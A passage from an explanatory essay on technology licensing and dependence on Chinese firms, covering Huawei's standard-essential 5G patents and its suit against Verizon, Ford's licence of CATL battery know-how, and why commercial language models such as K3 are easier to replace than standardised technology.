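A phone designed in California has to work with a network in Thailand, so the industry agrees in advance on how phones and networks exchange signals. For 5G, it did so through 3GPP, a partnership of standards organisations in which engineers from rival companies propose methods and choose between them. In 2016, for example, 3GPP chose a technique called polar codes, which Huawei had promoted, to protect 5G's control signals from errors.

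Suppose Huawei has a valid patent on a step that the 5G standard requires. Every phone that follows the standard takes this step, so its maker infringes the patent unless someone has paid for a licence. The maker cannot substitute its own method, because the phone would then be unable to communicate with the network. Such a patent is called "standard-essential", and the maker can avoid it only by leaving the 5G market or persuading a court that the patent is invalid.

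This gives the owner more power than the invention justifies. Suppose that before 3GPP chose the patented method, another method would have done the same job for 20 cents more per phone. So the patented method was worth 20 cents per phone. Once every network uses it, a company that earns $40 per phone would pay up to $40 rather than stop selling phones. To limit this power, standards organisations ask patent owners to promise to license their patents on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. Companies still argue in court over what is reasonable, but an owner that has made this promise can't easily refuse to license a competitor. The public K3 licence contains no such promise.

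The organisations do not usually check whether a patent is essential, and companies declare many that are not. Demands for payment therefore often begin with long negotiations over which patents are essential.

A single company's licence fee can be low. In 2021 Huawei announced that it would charge at most $2.50 for each 5G phone, which is 0.5 per cent of the price of a $500 phone. Moonshot reportedly asked cloud companies for up to 30 per cent of their K3 revenue. But a phone maker's total bill is much higher than Huawei's fee because it also has to pay Qualcomm, Ericsson, Nokia and others, whereas a cloud company needs only Moonshot's permission to sell K3.

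### Huawei's claim against Verizon

Huawei began talks with Verizon, one of the largest American phone companies, in February 2019. It wanted more than $1 billion for the use of over 230 patents, according to Android Central's *Huawei is suing Verizon over allegedly violating 12 of its patents*. The sum was less than 1 per cent of Verizon's revenue for the year. The talks broke down in January 2020, and Huawei sued Verizon in two Texas courts about two weeks later, as Engadget reported in *Huawei sues Verizon after patent talks break down* (2020).

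The lawsuits covered only 12 patents, on matters such as how networks fit data into the available capacity. The Verge reported that none of them involved 5G, though Engadget described them as relevant to technical standards. The case therefore shows that a Chinese company can demand payment from an American network, but it does not show that Verizon needed Huawei's permission to build 5G.

Verizon called the lawsuit "nothing more than a PR stunt", according to Tom's Hardware's *Verizon Calls Huawei Patent Infringement Lawsuit a 'Sneak Attack'*. Verizon and Huawei settled both cases in July 2021, three days into a jury trial, Law360 reported. They did not publish the terms, so how much Verizon paid is not publicly known. The settlement also left open whether Verizon infringed the patents and whether the patents were valid.

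The US government had put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but this did not stop Huawei from using American courts. Senator Marco Rubio proposed a law that year to keep companies like Huawei from enforcing American patents, but Congress did not pass it. It might have saved Verizon money, but it would also have invited China to treat American patents in the same way, and American companies had more to lose. Huawei said it had earned $1.4 billion from patent licences since 2015 and paid over $6 billion for other companies' technology. About 80 per cent of those payments, or roughly $4.8 billion, went to American companies, which is more than three times what Huawei collected from all its licensees.

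### Huawei's offer and the cost of removing its equipment

In September 2019 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, offered to license all of the company's 5G technology to a Western buyer for a single payment. The buyer would get the patents, source code, hardware designs and production know-how, and could change the code without Huawei's involvement. Ren soon added that he would prefer an American company and would give it an exclusive licence.

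No American company accepted. The US no longer had a large maker of mobile network equipment, so a buyer would have had to build a new business to compete with Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, which already sold 5G equipment to American networks. It would also have had to develop the next generation itself or ask Huawei for another licence. Huawei's technology was good, but American phone companies could buy similar equipment from friendly countries without the political trouble.

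Congress instead paid to remove the Huawei equipment that American networks already had. Most of it belonged to small rural phone companies, which had bought it because it was cheap. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. The Federal Communications Commission later put the cost at $4.98 billion, so many companies could expect only about 40 per cent of what they needed until Congress agreed in December 2024 to cover the remaining $3.08 billion. The largest networks, including Verizon and AT&T, used hardly any Huawei equipment. The bill would have been far higher if they had bought it too.

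Removing Huawei's equipment did not end the need for patent licences, because the Nokia or Ericsson equipment that replaced it follows the same standards. Removal did address the security concern that a manufacturer could use updates to spy on traffic or shut down a network. A patent gives its owner the right to sue but no access to the network. The US could therefore keep Huawei out of its networks for security reasons while American companies kept paying for its inventions.

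### What Ford licenses from CATL

Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries contain no nickel or cobalt, so they cost less than the batteries in most American electric cars, though they store less energy for their weight. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the chemistry in the 1990s. The American company A123 Systems made LFP batteries until it went bankrupt in 2012 and a Chinese company bought most of it. Chinese manufacturers could use the original patents without a fee if they sold the batteries only in China. By the time those patents expired around 2022, Chinese manufacturers made nearly all the world's LFP batteries and, according to InsideEVs, had patented many improvements.

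In February 2023 Ford announced a plant in Marshall, Michigan, that would use CATL's production knowledge and services. Ford's subsidiary owns and runs the plant, and CATL has no share in it. Ford's *BlueOval Battery Park Michigan* describes the original plan as a $3.5 billion plant with 2,500 jobs and capacity for 35 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year, enough for about 400,000 cars. Ford later cut the plan to $3 billion, 1,700 jobs and 20 gigawatt-hours as electric cars sold more slowly than it had expected.

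The plant began making cells in October 2026 (International Business Times, *Ford Starts Making EV Battery Cells in Michigan With China's CATL Technology*, 2026). Ford (2026) announced on 18 November that it had shipped the first cells to Kentucky for prototypes of the Fathom, an electric pickup that it plans to deliver from late 2027. Ford will therefore wait more than four years between signing the agreement and selling a vehicle that uses these cells.

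Kothari reports in *Ford Fathom's LFP Batteries Begin Production In Michigan* that CATL's engineers helped set up thousands of production tools and train workers. The cell was designed only for Ford, so Ford is mainly paying to learn how to manufacture it well. Huxiu explains why this is hard to learn from a manual. Each cell takes about six and a half days to make and check, including five days of monitoring for small voltage changes that could indicate a hidden defect. If 10 per cent of the cells failed, the plant would lose 2 gigawatt-hours of its yearly capacity. A company that has already run many such factories will recognise the cause of a fault sooner.

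Ford had alternatives. South Korea's LG Energy Solution already makes LFP batteries in the US for storing electricity, and Ford could have spent longer developing its own process. Alan Clarke, the Ford executive in charge of the project, said licensing was the fastest route to an affordable electric car. Ford was paying to save time, like the buyer in the earlier example who would otherwise wait for a domestic developer.

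American tax credits make that time valuable. The government pays manufacturers $35 for each kilowatt-hour of battery cells they produce in the US, so 20 gigawatt-hours would bring Ford

20,000,000 × $35 = $700 million

a year. The credit begins to shrink in 2030 and ends after 2032. Suppose the plant could run at full capacity from 2028 with CATL's help but only from 2030 without it. Ford would lose $1.4 billion in credits by going without, and it could not recover them later. The real amount is likely to be lower, because a new plant takes time to reach full capacity and the Fathom may not sell well enough to need it.

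The companies have not published CATL's fees. CATL is paid for its knowledge without investing in the plant, while Ford bears the risk that the plant will run well below capacity. That risk is serious, since Ford's electric car division lost $1.06 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu.

### Objections in Washington and limits in Beijing

Virginia's governor rejected the plant before Ford chose Michigan, calling it a front for the Chinese Communist Party. In September 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wrote that his department was "deeply alarmed" by Ford's reliance on CATL, which the Pentagon lists as having ties to China's military. He urged Ford to cut its ties with major Chinese companies. Ford replied that it "owns the plant, controls the operation and employs the workforce", as Shepardson reported in *Trump administration blasts Ford's business deals with Chinese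 firms* (2026). Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said the letter reflected "basic misunderstandings", according to Compton (2026). Republicans in Congress joined the criticism the next day, but neither they nor Duffy ordered Ford to stop.

Tax law affects the deal more than letters do. Since 2025, a manufacturer can lose the battery credit if a licence gives certain Chinese companies effective control over its production. Signs of control include collecting royalties for more than ten years, requiring the factory to buy the Chinese company's services for more than two, and withholding knowledge the factory needs to run on its own. These are sensible tests of whether a buyer is learning a technology or only renting it. Ford still expected to receive the credit in November 2026. But the law also counts most new licences with such companies as control, whatever their terms, so another carmaker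 that copied Ford's deal today would probably lose the credit.

Physical security at the plant is stricter than for most software. A wall separates the area where cells are made from the area where they are assembled into packs, and Huxiu reports that CATL's engineers may enter only the cell-making area. This limits what they can learn about Ford's vehicles, but it does not address the main worry of Ford's critics, that an American industry could come to depend on CATL for each new generation of batteries.

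Beijing has begun to control that supply. In July 2025 it added advanced methods of making LFP cathode material to its catalogue of restricted exports. The cathode is the part of the battery that contains the iron phosphate. In October China announced further controls on battery materials, equipment and technology, but in November it suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States.

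The 2025 catalogue covers making the powder but not turning it into cells, and Ford buys its powder from suppliers outside China. The restriction may therefore hurt Ford indirectly, by making it harder for those suppliers to match the best Chinese powder. A new licence from CATL for a better cell could need Beijing's approval if it included restricted technology. But neither CATL nor the Chinese government can take back what Ford's engineers have already learned. Ford plans to use that experience at a Kentucky plant making batteries for storing electricity, and is also developing a different chemistry of its own.

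### Why language models are easier to replace

No technical standard forces companies to use one developer's language model. Two phones have to encode a signal in the same way to communicate, but a bank can use Claude while its customers use Kimi, because both models read and write ordinary text. A company that stops using Kimi loses only whatever Kimi does better, whereas a phone maker cannot make 5G phones without using the patents essential to the 5G standard.

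The standards that do exist in AI mostly make it easier to change suppliers. Many hosts accept requests in the format OpenAI designed for its own API, so a customer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. Anthropic published its Model Context Protocol for anyone to use as a common way to connect models to other software. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that Google could copy the parts of a programming interface that programmers already knew how to use. The ruling makes it harder for an AI developer to demand a licence just because a competitor's model accepts the same commands.

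Patents could still matter. Google has an American patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models, and a developer could infringe it even by training its own model from scratch. Google seems never to have sued anyone over the patent. If it did, the developer might argue that the patent covers only an abstract mathematical idea. The US Supreme Court has refused to protect such ideas since the 1970s, and in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) it applied that rule more strictly to inventions carried out on a computer. But like TI in 1986, American companies could fall behind in building models and still own inventions that a Chinese developer needs to sell its models in the US.

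Ford's deal resembles an AI licence more closely than Huawei's patents do, because Ford could have used another technology but paid CATL to avoid a delay. However, CATL is also teaching Ford how to make batteries, so Ford should become less dependent on CATL as its engineers gain experience. A company that downloads K3 gets a finished model and learns little about how to train the next one, unless it also does its own training, as Cursor did.

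Timescales also differ between hardware and AI models. Ford and CATL took more than three years to go from an agreement to the first cells, and TI's licences lasted five or ten years. Those terms make sense for a factory that will run for decades. A cloud company can install K3 in days, but a competing model may match it within months. The company would be foolish to promise Moonshot a fixed fee for ten years, and it would be equally risky for Moonshot to count on revenue from a single model for that long.

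Replacing a model such as K3 should also cost much less than replacing Huawei's equipment did, because no hardware has to be removed from phone masts. In the earlier example, adapting a company's software to another model cost $3 million. Even if 500 American companies each spent that much, the total would be $1.5 billion, less than a third of the cost of clearing Huawei and ZTE equipment out of small phone networks. Replacement would cost more if companies used Chinese models to run factories or power stations, where engineers would have to test every replacement slowly and carefully.

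A government rule could also make AI developers depend on foreign patents, even where the technology itself does not. Suppose the US required all AI systems to use a particular watermarking method so that people could recognise their outputs. If a Chinese company had patented the method, every American developer would need a licence from that company, however good the developer's own models were. Standards organisations usually ask about patents before choosing a method, and a government writing such a rule would be wise to do the same.
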